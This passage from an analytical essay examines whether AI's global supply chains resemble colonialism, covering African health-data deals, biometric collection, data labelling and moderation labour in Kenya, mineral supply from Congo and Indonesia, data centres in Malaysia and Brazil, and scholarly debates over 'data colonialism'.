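Uganda gave the United States more access to its health data than Kenya did. Uganda's data agreement, which ProPublica obtained, gives the United States direct, real-time access to nine health data systems for seven years, including the one that manages individual medical records. The agreement provides for sharing totals with identifying details removed. The State Department told ProPublica that it receives only the kinds of anonymised totals that health programmes have used for years, and no personal information. Uganda is to receive up to $1.7 billion over five years, but the amount falls each year,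 and by 2030 it will be 45% lower than when Trump returned to office.

If a company develops a medicine mainly from a country's sample, five of the six specimen-sharing agreements that ProPublica read put American needs ahead of that country's request for the medicine. Only Nigeria obtained a commitment to priority access and donations.

Ghana and Zimbabwe turned down American health aid deals. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that Ghana would have received five years of aid in exchange for 25 years of health records. Ten American entities could have used the data without asking Ghana for approval each time. Zimbabwe's spokesman complained that the United States promised no access to vaccines made from Zimbabwean samples and offered no disease data in return. The article was published by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest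 in presenting American aid badly, but ProPublica also reports that both governments rejected their deals in part over data.

Zambia held out before signing a health financing agreement with the United States in October 2026. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the agreement contains no data or specimen terms and that the United States will still provide $1.52 billion, with Zambia adding $975 million. Zambian officials had spoken of a $3.6 billion deal earlier that week, but nothing shows that the total is lower because the clauses were removed. The United States was evidently willing to do without Zambia's data, so some of the countries that signed earlier may have conceded more than they needed to.

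Whether these exchanges were fair depends on what they are compared with. Uganda is much better off than it would be with no American aid, but it is giving more and getting less than it did before 2025, when the United States supplied such aid without asking for direct benefits in return. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, told ProPublica that a country that takes the deal will be exploited and one that refuses will see its people die. A government facing that choice has very little bargaining power, even when it signs willingly.

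The connection with AI is still mostly hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that an AI company has trained a model on data from these agreements. Totals from clinics can help a model forecast malaria outbreaks, but training a model to read X-rays requires images from individual patients. Critics worry because officials with a login to a medical records system may be able to see more than totals, and because researchers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

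### Eyes, faces and voices

Worldcoin, a project of the American company Tools for Humanity, aims to let people prove online that they are human and not AI. It photographs a person's irises with a device called the Orb and turns the pattern into a code that can be checked against everyone else's. In Kenya in the summer of 2023, Worldcoin gave people who agreed to a scan tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50, more than a week's average income. About 350,000 Kenyans signed up before the government stopped the scans that August.

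The dispute was over whether people had really consented. The company said they had, and that it deleted the photographs unless a user chose to let it keep them. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, went to court, and in May 2025 the High Court ruled that consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency was invalid and that the company had not adequately assessed the risks to people's data. The judge gave the company seven days to delete the biometric data, under the supervision of Kenya's data protection commissioner. But deleting photographs doesn't remove what a recognition system has already learned from them.

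In March 2018, Zimbabwe's government signed an agreement with CloudWalk, a Chinese face-recognition company, to supply systems for places such as airports and stations. According to press reports at the time, CloudWalk would in return get images of Zimbabweans' faces to train its software. Such images are valuable to developers because face recognition trained mostly on lighter-skinned people makes more mistakes with Black faces. Better accuracy could spare innocent Zimbabweans from false matches, but it would also help their government track opponents. CloudWalk could sell the improved software anywhere.

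Neither CloudWalk nor Zimbabwe's government published their agreement, and it is unclear how many images, if any, reached China. The case is still good evidence of what the company wanted and what the government was willing to offer. Zimbabweans had little means of objecting, since their country had no general data protection law until 2021.

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in New Zealand, kept its data. New Zealand is a rich country, but the Māori nearly lost their language under colonial policies. In the interview *Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), the journalist Karen Hao describes how Te Hiku built a speech recognition tool to transcribe its archive of elders speaking the language, and consulted the community throughout. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku promised never to hand the data to large technology companies, which its leaders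 compare to settlers who took Māori land and then tried to sell it back.

That refusal protected Te Hiku's own recordings but not the language as a whole. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in 2022, on audio from the web, including 1,381 hours it had labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that companies without ties to the community were profiting from its language. Some speakers may still want widely used products to understand them, whoever makes those products. Through Te Hiku, the community gained a tool it controls, and the people who contributed recordings knew what the recordings were for.

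### How much is the data worth?

Copying data, unlike taking land or copper, leaves the original in place. Kenya would still have had all its health records after sharing them, and its own researchers could have used them. Users of free services also get something of value in return for their data. But copying can still do harm by revealing a patient's private information or by letting a foreign company bring a product to market before a local one does.

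Much of the data may also be worth less than governments hope. *AI's Political Impact* says data in many developing countries is scattered across government agencies and informal systems and divided among dozens or hundreds of languages, with each portion often too small to justify a specialised model. Someone also has to clean and label the data, and companies often send that work to poorer countries too. A developer that can do without a country's data has less reason to take it unfairly, but the country also has less to bargain with.

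Hao argues that calling poor countries "data rich" encourages them to give away their data in exchange for a place in the AI industry, which strengthens richer countries. She would prefer them to build small models for their own problems. Te Hiku shows that this can work when a few hundred hours of recordings are enough. It is harder to see how it would work for health data, where the countries concerned needed the aid more than the US government needed their records.

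The price a developer would pay for data also leaves out much of what matters to the people the data describes. One patient's HIV diagnosis adds almost nothing to a large data set, but the patient could lose a job or a marriage if it were disclosed.

### Trade agreements and the right to keep data at home

Some governments try to keep data in the country by requiring companies to store or process it there. Byrne (2026), in *Data infrastructure in the AI era*, reports that the number of such laws has more than doubled since 2017, and cites an OECD count of nearly 100 measures in 40 countries by 2023. She warns that incompatible rules raise costs and keep researchers from the varied data needed to build good models.

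Trade agreements limit how far governments can go to keep data within their borders. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam, obliges each country to let companies send data abroad in the course of business. It also forbids members from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business. A government can depart from these rules for a legitimate public purpose, but only if the measure doesn't discriminate arbitrarily, isn't a disguised restriction on trade, and restricts no more than the purpose requires.

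Suppose Peru required every health app to keep its records in Peru, and Japan, another member of the agreement, complained on behalf of a Japanese company. Peru could defend the law as a protection of privacy, but the panel hearing the case would ask whether encryption, or a contract with the foreign data centre, would protect patients just as well. If so, Peru would probably lose. Its case would be weaker still if it had passed the law so that Peruvian companies could train models on the records, because the agreement exists partly to stop governments from favouring local companies in this way. A law that keeps data at home is therefore easier to defend if its purpose is to protect people than if its purpose is to build an industry.

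The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is stricter than the CPTPP. It bans requirements for local servers and omits the CPTPP's exception for public purposes, leaving only the general exceptions found in most trade agreements. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China and much of South-East Asia, is looser because it lets each government decide for itself whether a restriction is necessary.

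The CPTPP's rules on digital trade don't cover information that a government holds, so they would not stop a member from keeping public hospital records within its borders. They apply mostly to data that private companies collect from people who use their products. Even without such an agreement, governments can come under pressure to let data leave the country. In July 2025 Indonesia accepted an American tariff of 19%, instead of the 32% it had faced, in a deal that included a promise to give companies certainty about moving personal data to the United States.

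Poor countries also gain from open data flows. A call centre in Manila can't serve American customers unless their details can reach the Philippines, and a start-up in Nairobi may depend on servers abroad. But the rules that protect these flows don't require a company that profits from a country's data to pay for it or to share what it has learned.

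## What labour, minerals, energy and water do poorer countries supply?

Developers can train AI models on raw text from the web, but they also need people to mark the cyclists in a video, judge which of two answers is better, or identify disturbing posts. Much of this work goes to countries with almost no AI chips. Poorer countries also supply some of the metals in AI hardware, and a growing number provide land, electricity and water for data centres. How much they earn depends a good deal on how easily buyers could find other suppliers.

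### Labelling, rating and moderating

Labellers attach descriptions to examples. Contract workers in Nairobi have reviewed and labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to help train the company's AI, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Raters compare a model's answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they chose. Content moderators decide which posts break a platform's rules, and their decisions can also train software to detect such posts.

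Technology companies rarely employ these people directly and instead buy their work from outsourcing companies, which hire staff in offices or find workers through online platforms. A moderators' union and a Swiss non-profit traced such work from 39 African countries to subcontractors and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that most of the subcontractors were in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four in Africa. Much of the subcontractors' profit therefore probably leaves Africa too.

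In 2023 the magazine Time reported that Kenyan workers had read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for it. OpenAI paid the outsourcing company, Sama, $12.50 for each hour of work, and the workers took home $1.32 to $2.00 of that (11 to 16%). The Kenyan minimum wage was about $1.20 an hour. Sama said its rate also covered offices, managers, quality checks and benefits.

*AI's Political Impact* attributes such wages partly to monopsony, a market with so few employers that they can hold pay down. In the standard model, if a 1% pay rise brings an employer *e*% more workers, the most profitable wage is *e*/(1 + *e*) of what one more worker adds to its revenue. If *e* is 2, the most profitable wage for a labeller who adds $3 an hour is $2. Whether this describes Kenya is hard to check, because thousands of people contribute to one model and each person's contribution is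 hard to measure.

#### Compared with what?

A randomised trial in Nairobi provides some evidence of what labellers would have earned otherwise. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports on 1,115 young applicants to a Sama training course. The researchers assigned 548 to the course and a job referral to Sama, 286 to the course alone and 281 to neither. About two and a half years later, the people with referrals earned 37% more than those assigned neither the course nor a referral. The gain was 60% for women and 26% for men.

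Only about half of those with referrals worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice the average for everyone with a referral. The course alone brought no clear benefit, which suggests that the gain came from the job. At the time, Sama's pay and benefits averaged $301 a month, about 2.5 times the minimum wage. The trial was run with Sama and ended around the start of the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about newer platforms or labelling work today.

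More recent evidence is less favourable but comes from small samples. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers, interviewed 32 Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda. It recruited them through unions, other contacts and social media because Sama had not given it access to its offices or let it survey the whole workforce. Workers described living hand to mouth, and even those with several years' service had no permanent contract. Sama scored three out of ten, down from five in 2023, though Fairwork may withhold a point simply because it lacks evidence.

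WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers during a wave of layoffs. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs. Six in ten called the work mentally exhausting.

| Kenyan pay or benchmark | Shillings a month | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
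| Women in WageIndicator's survey, 2026 | 21,850 | Main employer or platform only |
| Men in the same survey | 26,107 | Main employer or platform only |
| Sama's lowest salary, from August 2025 | 30,805 | The average is higher |
| Living wage in rural Kericho, 2025 | 34,604 | Not an estimate for Nairobi |
| Average employee, 2025 | 56,566 | Adjusted for inflation, so not in current prices |
| Former Facebook moderators | 60,000 | Pay before their jobs ended in 2023 |

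The living wage comes from the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2025), and the average is the yearly figure in The Standard's *Poor pay, double taxation and falling incomes mask Kenya's growth*, converted to a monthly amount. Sama's lowest salary is 11% below the rural living wage. But most Kenyans don't have a formal job. allAfrica reports official figures of 18.1 million informal workers in 2025 and 3.3 million in formal wage employment, so a labeller's most likely alternative is informal work.

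Newsday puts the moderators' pay at about $414 a month, which was good by Kenyan standards. American contractors doing the same job for Facebook earned about $15 an hour in 2019, or roughly $2,600 a month, more than six times as much. Kenyan prices are about a third of American ones, so the Americans could buy about twice as much with their pay.

#### Moderation and the courts

Moderators can watch murders, suicides and child abuse for hours a day. According to *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook through Sama, and 81% of them had severe PTSD symptoms. They were among about 185 people suing Meta, so the figure can't be applied to all moderators. About six in ten of the claimants had severe symptoms, even if none of the others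 did.

Daniel Motaung, a whistleblower, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya in May 2022, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, and other moderators followed in 2023. They allege forced labour, human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and harm to their mental health. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but lost its appeal on that point in September 2024. The Kenyan moderators are still waiting for a trial, whereas Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle American moderators' claims of harm to their mental health.

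In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to face cross-examination, and refused to throw out Motaung's amended claim (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). Another 30 workers sued Meta for 3.6 billion shillings in a complaint that covers AI training on smart-glasses footage as well as moderation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, 2026). The dispute continued in November, when a Kenyan rights group called for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

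The Kenyan government wants more outsourcing jobs, and *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side. Parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 workers petitioned against the bill, alleging that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless it passed.

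Buyers can leave, as Meta did in April 2026 when it ended its contract with Sama. Sama then announced 1,108 redundancies, about a third of its Kenyan workforce. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of leaving to escape accountability. The layoffs followed a Swedish newspaper investigation into how workers in Nairobi saw private footage from Meta's smart glasses, but the public evidence doesn't establish why Meta left. Whatever the reason, a government that sees a thousand jobs disappear within weeks will hesitate to raise labour standards on its own.

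#### Is AI replacing its own trainers?

Better models are changing this work and may be reducing it. Models can now draft many labels and rate each other's answers, and computers can check much of their mathematics and code without a human rater. Developers increasingly pay for expert judgement instead. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers and said it would hire many more specialists. Recruitment companies offer doctors, lawyers and programmers $50 an hour or more to test models, and many of these experts live in rich countries.

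A Kenyan doctor could compete for such work, but it offers little to most people who label images. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his experience. This is a change from the trial, in which people who had left Sama still earned more than the control group.

The evidence suggests that ordinary data labelling is a trade on poor terms. The gains are very unequal and the jobs are insecure, but workers in the best study were better off than they would have been without the job. Content moderation has seriously harmed at least some of the people who did it. Forced labour and trafficking would be coercion, but the Kenyan courts have not yet decided whether either took place.

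### Ore, refineries and bargaining power

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and about two-fifths of its tantalum. AI hardware uses cobalt in chip wiring and tantalum in capacitors, small parts that steady the current on circuit boards. Congo is also a leading producer of copper, which data centres need for cables and transformers. But AI accounts for a small part of the demand. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres would need about 2% of the world's copper in 2030. Most cobalt goes into batteries, so the car industry affects a Congolese miner's income far more than AI does.

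Congo ships most of its cobalt as cobalt hydroxide, a powder that manufacturers can't use until a refinery has purified it. Most of the refineries are in China, and in 2024 they typically paid little more than half the market price of the metal in the powder. Chinese companies also own most of Congo's largest cobalt mines. Congo receives wages, taxes, royalties and income from some minority stakes, while the foreign owners keep most of the profit from mining and nearly all the profit from refining.

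Without refineries, Congo also lacks the leverage China has with rare earths. It couldn't deny cobalt to the United States, for example, because Chinese refiners decide who buys the cobalt they process.

Congo can still influence the price of cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025, when cobalt cost about $21,000 a tonne, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. By the end of 2025 the price was more than $48,000. At that price, the quota would be worth about $4.6 billion a year, as much as the 220,000 tonnes Congo mined in 2024 would have fetched at the earlier price. Congo could therefore earn the same money by selling less than half as much cobalt.

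This works only while buyers lack alternatives. Many carmakers already use cobalt-free batteries, and Indonesia produces more cobalt each year as a by-product of nickel. A high cobalt price encourages both. The quotas also do not by themselves bring refineries to Congo, where even the mines struggle to get enough electricity.

#### The agreement with the United States

Congo has also offered access to its minerals in return for political support. On 4 December 2025 it signed a strategic partnership with the United States in Washington, the same day the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace accord there. Congo agreed to list mining sites in a "strategic asset reserve", for which American and allied investors would get the first chance to make an offer. It also agreed to send more of its state companies' metal by rail to Angola's Atlantic port of Lobito.

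Congo hoped to gain investment, a second group of buyers and American pressure on Rwanda, which backs the M23 rebels in eastern Congo. A second group of buyers could force Chinese companies to offer better terms, but giving one group of investors first refusal may discourage others from bidding. Congo received no American promise to defend it, and M23 took the city of Uvira within days of the ceremony. The agreement mentions processing in Congo, but its commitments on who can invest and where the metal goes are more specific.

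The war matters when judging these terms, because a government that has lost two provincial capitals to rebels negotiates from a weak position, even if the other party did not attack it. Uganda faced a similar problem when it traded health data for aid it could hardly do without.

M23 also profits from the minerals directly. In 2024 it captured Rubaya, one of the world's largest sources of tantalum ore, and United Nations experts estimated that it collected about $800,000 a month in taxes there. Traders smuggled much of the ore into Rwanda and mixed it with local production, so a company that buys a capacitor may be unable to tell whether its money helped pay for the war. The harm to third parties here is well documented, although AI companies account for only a very small share of the demand.

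#### Indonesia's ban on raw nickel

Indonesia shows how a country can move from exporting raw minerals to processing them. In 2020 it restored a ban on nickel ore exports that it had earlier relaxed, so the ore had to be processed in Indonesia. Its exports of processed nickel rose from a few billion dollars a year to more than $30 billion in 2022. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization and won in November 2022. Indonesia appealed, but the WTO's appeals body had no judges, so the ruling had no legal force.

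The ban succeeded because Chinese steelmakers relied on Indonesian ore and had the money and technology to build smelters quickly. Indonesia also had plenty of coal to power them. Its 2023 ban on bauxite exports worked less well because Chinese refineries could buy bauxite from Guinea and Australia instead, and Indonesia had too few refineries to use what it mined. A country hoping to produce gallium from its bauxite would face the same difficulty.

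Even in nickel, Indonesia gained factories but not control of the industry. Chinese companies own about three-quarters of its nickel refining capacity, and many investors received long tax holidays, so export figures greatly overstate what stayed in the country. By Liu and Turobov's count, Vietnam is in a similar position. The smelters have also brought coal smoke, deforestation and dangerous work. In December 2023, an explosion at a Chinese-owned smelter killed 21 people.

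Indonesia's terms were still better than Congo's. Its workers and suppliers earned money from a stage of production that used to happen abroad, and the smelters are hard to move. Congo's dealings with Chinese refiners look like ordinary trade on poor terms. Its agreement with the United States is harder to classify, because Congo was legally free to refuse it but signed under the pressure of a war.

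### Electricity and water for data centres

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Operators can remove the heat by evaporating water or by running chillers and fans, which use less water but more electricity. A site that draws 200 megawatts around the clock uses 4.8 million kilowatt-hours a day. If it evaporated 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour, a common estimate for older designs, it would need 8.6 million litres of water a day. At 0.05 litres for each kilowatt-hour, it would need 240,000 litres a day. A government can therefore greatly influence water use through the designs it allows.

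#### Johor

The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a strait from Singapore, which paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and power. Developers moved to Johor, which had hardly any large data centres in 2021. By 2025 it had several hundred megawatts of data centre capacity, with several gigawatts more planned. By mid-2025, Malaysia's main electricity company had signed contracts to supply data centres with about six gigawatts, more than a quarter of peak demand in Peninsular Malaysia. The data centres were actually using far less, since new sites take years to fill.

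Before water ran short in practice, data centres in Johor and two other Malaysian states had asked for about 800 million litres a day, and the national regulator said less than a fifth of that was available. Johor began rejecting applications in 2024 and later stopped approving the designs that use the most water. *AI's Political Impact* reports a backlash among local communities over the speed of the expansion.

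Malaysia gives approved investors a tax allowance of up to 100% of what they spend on a data centre. At the country's 24% company tax rate, an investor that spent $1 billion and used the whole allowance would save $240 million. Construction employs thousands of people for a year or two, but a site of that size might keep 200 permanent staff. Malaysia would then give up $1.2 million in tax for each permanent job. The cost would be lower if the investor would not have come without the allowance, and higher if the state also paid for power lines and reservoirs.

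Many of the users of Johor's data centres are in other countries. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is among the largest customers, and American cloud companies are building there too. Johor can therefore lose business because of a dispute between two other countries. Nvidia's halt to server shipments in November 2026 could leave Malaysia with substations and half-empty data centres, even though neither its government nor its people had broken any rule.

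#### Ceará

ByteDance is also the customer for a data centre in Caucaia, in the dry north-eastern Brazilian state of Ceará. TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) there, with wind farms supplying the power. The site is in an export zone, where companies pay little or no tax on imported equipment. The developers promise a closed cooling system that needs little water. The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, object that the state licensed the project without consulting them. They also fear for their water in a municipality that has repeatedly declared drought emergencies.

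The main user will be a foreign company, but Brazil has tried to keep some of the computing power for itself. Under a temporary measure of September 2025, data centres that wanted a federal tax break had to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the Brazilian market and use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. On a 200-megawatt site, the 10% requirement would reserve 20 megawatts for Brazilian customers, though hospitals and universities might not be able to afford to rent it.

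Local opposition can change a project, at least where a court will hear residents and the company can afford another design. In Santiago, Chile, residents fought a Google data centre that would have drawn on the city's aquifer. In 2024 an environmental court ordered a reassessment of how climate change would affect the aquifer, and Google said it would start again with air cooling.

#### Who can walk away?

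Competition for investment weakens each government's bargaining position before construction starts. India offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers discounted electricity, according to *AI's Political Impact*. Once a company has built something it can't move, the host government has more bargaining power and can raise taxes or renegotiate the price of land and electricity. The World Bank's chapter calls this the obsolescing bargain, and notes that investors who expect it may commit less.

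A host country has less bargaining power over a data centre than over a smelter. Chips account for much of a data centre's value and become outdated within a few years. If the host has raised taxes by then, the operator can install the new chips in another country. A government that has called the data centre part of its AI sovereignty has even less bargaining power, because it would take the blame if the project failed.

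The governments of Johor and Ceará both sought the investment, and Johor has turned some of it away, so neither case shows buyers using coercion. The terms look poor where a foreign company gets a large tax break, employs few people and uses most of the computing power itself. Harm to neighbours is a real risk, but most published figures are requests and forecasts. Comparing household water supplies and electricity bills before and after the data centres opened would give better evidence.

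## Is "colonialism" the right word?

Critics were comparing foreign control of communications to empire long before today's language models. In *Mass Communications and American Empire* (1969), the American scholar Herbert Schiller argued that the United States was extending its power through television programmes, satellites and broadcasting equipment. People in a newly independent country that imported all three would still learn about the world largely from American commercial media.

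Schiller worried mainly about what flowed into poor countries, and by the 1970s some of their governments were making the same complaint. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian describes how Latin American countries called for a New International Information Order to end the industrial North's control of undersea cables, news services and televised entertainment. More recent writers worry at least as much about what flows out, and they disagree about who is taking it.

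### From satellites to data

The South African scholar Michael Kwet (2019) blames the American companies that own the software, cloud services and networks other countries depend on. He calls the result "imperial control at the architecture level of the digital ecosystem", a phrase Salami quotes. If all of a country's schools use one American platform, for example, the platform's owner decides what records to keep and which other programs will work with it. Kwet regards this as a direct continuation of older economic imperialism. Ownership matters most in his account, and much of his argument would still apply if the companies collected no data.

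In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out a theory in which data is the main thing taken. They describe their subject in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021) as "the continuous extraction of economic value from human life through data". They build on historians such as Sven Beckert, who argues that slavery and colonial seizure were at the core of industrial capitalism and not just a crude stage before it. Colonial powers took land they declared empty, and companies now treat the record of people's lives as equally free for the taking. Couldry and Mejias conclude that this seizure of data could make a new stage of capitalism possible, as the seizure of land once did. Their account of the past rests on serious scholarship, but nobody can yet check their forecast of a new stage.

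They mean the word literally. Thatcher and colleagues, who had proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, offered it only as a metaphor.

Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, with Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac (2020), looked for colonial patterns in AI systems and in how developers make them. Salami applies their three categories to Africa. Algorithmic oppression includes face recognition that fails on Black faces, algorithmic exploitation includes cheap labelling, and algorithmic dispossession includes Africa's absence from the bodies that write rules for AI. Colonialism in this sense doesn't require a coloniser, because a well-meaning developer can reproduce an old hierarchy just by training a model on records from when it was in force.

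In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao calls the AI companies themselves empires. She accuses them of taking other people's work to train their models, exploiting the people who label data, hiring so many researchers that few are left to study AI independently, and justifying it all by promising to benefit humanity. Hao presents empire as a metaphor and acknowledges that the companies don't use the violence of the old empires.

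Because of these differences, evidence against one version may not count against another. If Huawei displaced American suppliers across Africa, Kwet would have to rewrite his account, but Couldry and Mejias would hardly need to change theirs, because it covers China as well. If companies began paying everyone a fair price for data, that would undermine much of Couldry and Mejias's case but little of Kwet's.

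### The Pope and the prime minister

Pope Leo XIV used the word in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026. *“Magnifica humanitas” and the risk of the digital age*, a summary from the Catholic missionary society SMA, quotes him describing a colonialism that "appropriates data, transforming personal lives into exploitable information". Leo is especially concerned about health records, genetic maps and demographic information from fragile regions that the great powers otherwise ignore. He calls such data the new "rare earths" of power, because whoever combines it can train predictive models and influence who gets medicines and investment.

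His claim is narrower than Couldry and Mejias's, and easier to test. It describes the American requests for African health data well, although the connection between those requests and AI is still mostly hypothetical. It is also conditional, since Leo warns that unless people regain control of their data, "the digital age will not be post-colonial, but colonial in another form" (quoted in an opinion article on Apolitical, a website for public servants).

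Philip Davis, prime minister of the Bahamas, was blunter at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026. "This is colonisation by data. It does not arrive with ships and flags," he said, according to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). He argued that digital platforms could take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their own identity that others had shaped. The speech was about much more than technology. Its text, *National Statement by Prime Minister Philip Davis at the 81st United Nations* (2026), says that the Caribbean was "somebody's backyard" for 500 years and that a sovereignty which must ask permission "is a lease". Days earlier, his government had been in a public dispute with Washington over undercover American drug agents in the Bahamas, as The Tribune's *PM: Powerful nations can't disregard rules* (2026) reports, though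 Davis didn't mention the dispute.

Earlier that month, Davis had opened a telecommunications forum in Nassau with the story of a lighthouse that the British Imperial Lighthouse Service built on a Bahamian cay in 1863 (Davis, 2026, *Prime Minister Davis's Remarks at the Opening Ceremony*). He said it was built because shipping interests elsewhere had asked for it, to protect their ships. A foreign data centre that mostly serves users abroad similarly occupies local land for the benefit of people elsewhere.

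Other leaders at the Assembly made similar complaints, but IANS quotes none of them using the word. Tonga said that Pacific data, biodiversity and traditional knowledge should not feed technologies that return little to the islands. Saint Lucia warned of a hierarchy in which a few companies and powerful states control the systems everyone else uses. The Maldives asked for a say in the rules.

### Comparing AI with colonial rule

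Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of "extractive elites", and a mindset that justifies the seizure. AI companies easily meet this definition, but so would many oil companies. Slobodian starts from the classic definition of an empire as a large, expanding state that rules diverse peoples through "difference, hierarchy, and nested sovereignty". No AI company fits that definition, but Couldry and Mejias insist that empire and colonialism are different, so they may not accept it as a test for colonialism. Comparing AI with colonial rule one feature at a time avoids choosing between the two definitions.

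| Feature of colonial rule | Historical example | Does AI resemble it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of self-rule | British government of India until 1947 | No |
| Coercion | French warships off Haiti, 1825 | Mostly not |
| Extraction | Silver from Potosí, in today's Bolivia | Partly |
| Blocked path to industry | British tax on Indian cloth, 1896 | Partly |
| Doctrine of superiority | Claims that colonised peoples couldn't govern themselves | Mostly not |
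| Imposed culture | English-language education in British India | Partly |

People under colonial rule couldn't vote out their governor, and Davis reminded the Assembly that nearly one person in three still lived under colonial rule in 1945. Today a government may lose access to a foreign model overnight, which is serious, but it keeps the right to make its own laws. Ghana and Zimbabwe can reject American terms for health data, a Kenyan court can annul its government's agreement, and in 2024 Brazil blocked Elon Musk's social network X until the company obeyed Brazilian judges.

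Couldry and Mejias see a parallel to colonial coercion in the long terms of service that people accept with one click. They compare these to the Requerimiento, which Spanish conquerors read aloud to Indigenous Americans in a language they didn't know, threatening them with dispossession and enslavement if they didn't accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church. In both cases the consent is largely a fiction, but someone who declines terms of service loses only the use of an app. Governments can face harsher pressure, since one that refuses an aid deal may lose the money that keeps its clinics open. Even that is far less coercive than what happened to Haiti, which had to compensate its former colonisers for its freedom while their warships stood offshore.

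Extraction is easier to find. Congo's cobalt leaves the country for good, and foreign companies keep most of the profit from refining it. Data is a weaker case because the original stays where it was, and because data extraction doesn't follow the old colonial pattern. Couldry and Mejias's own examples in 2026 are artists, filmmakers, musicians and writers whose work developers use to train AI, and many of these people live in rich countries. If revenue measures how much value a company extracts from people, Facebook extracts far more from a Canadian than from a Kenyan.

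Colonial governments could also keep a colony from industrialising. From 1896 the British government of India taxed cloth from Indian mills at 3.5%, the same rate as its duty on imported cloth, so that Indian mills would gain no advantage over those in Lancashire. The American chip rule of November 2026 has a similar effect in that it favours American-owned data centres in Brazil over Brazilian ones. Some trade agreements also limit how far governments can favour local companies. But the American government's stated aim is to keep chips from China, and Brazil still writes its own tax laws and can subsidise Brazilian companies, buy Chinese chips or download open-weight models. Indian mill owners had no government of their own to help them.

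Technology leaders come closest to a doctrine of superiority when they present their expansion into poor countries as help, which the communication researcher Toussaint Nothias, quoted in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, calls a "discourse of benevolence." This may be condescending and may hide a commercial motive, but praising a product is different from claiming that the customers are unfit to govern themselves. Racial bias in AI systems is a better parallel. Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin, whose work Couldry and Mejias discuss, argue that algorithms written in a deeply racist society can amplify its racism while appearing objective.

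### Whose values do models carry?

Colonial governments often imposed their culture deliberately. In 1835 the British administration in India decided to spend its education funds on teaching in English, after Thomas Macaulay, a senior official, wrote that one shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that AI can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Companies in rich countries build most of the leading models, using data that underrepresents everyone else. Countries without their own models then have to use these, which become the standard whether or not they suit local needs. Okolo and Raji call this a form of "technological colonialism".

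A model trained mostly on English text learns what English-speaking writers tend to say about marriage, religion or good manners. The developer then trains it further to give answers that fit its own guidelines. If a chatbot works better in English than in Swahili, a Kenyan student has a reason to write to it in English. That leaves less Swahili text for training the next model, which can reinforce the influence of English-speaking writers.

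Tao and colleagues (2024) gave five OpenAI models questions about values from international surveys and compared their answers with those of people in many countries. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers asked the newer models to answer as a person from a given country would, the answers moved closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries and territories. Users could therefore partly correct the bias, but only if they knew about it. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, so current models may differ.

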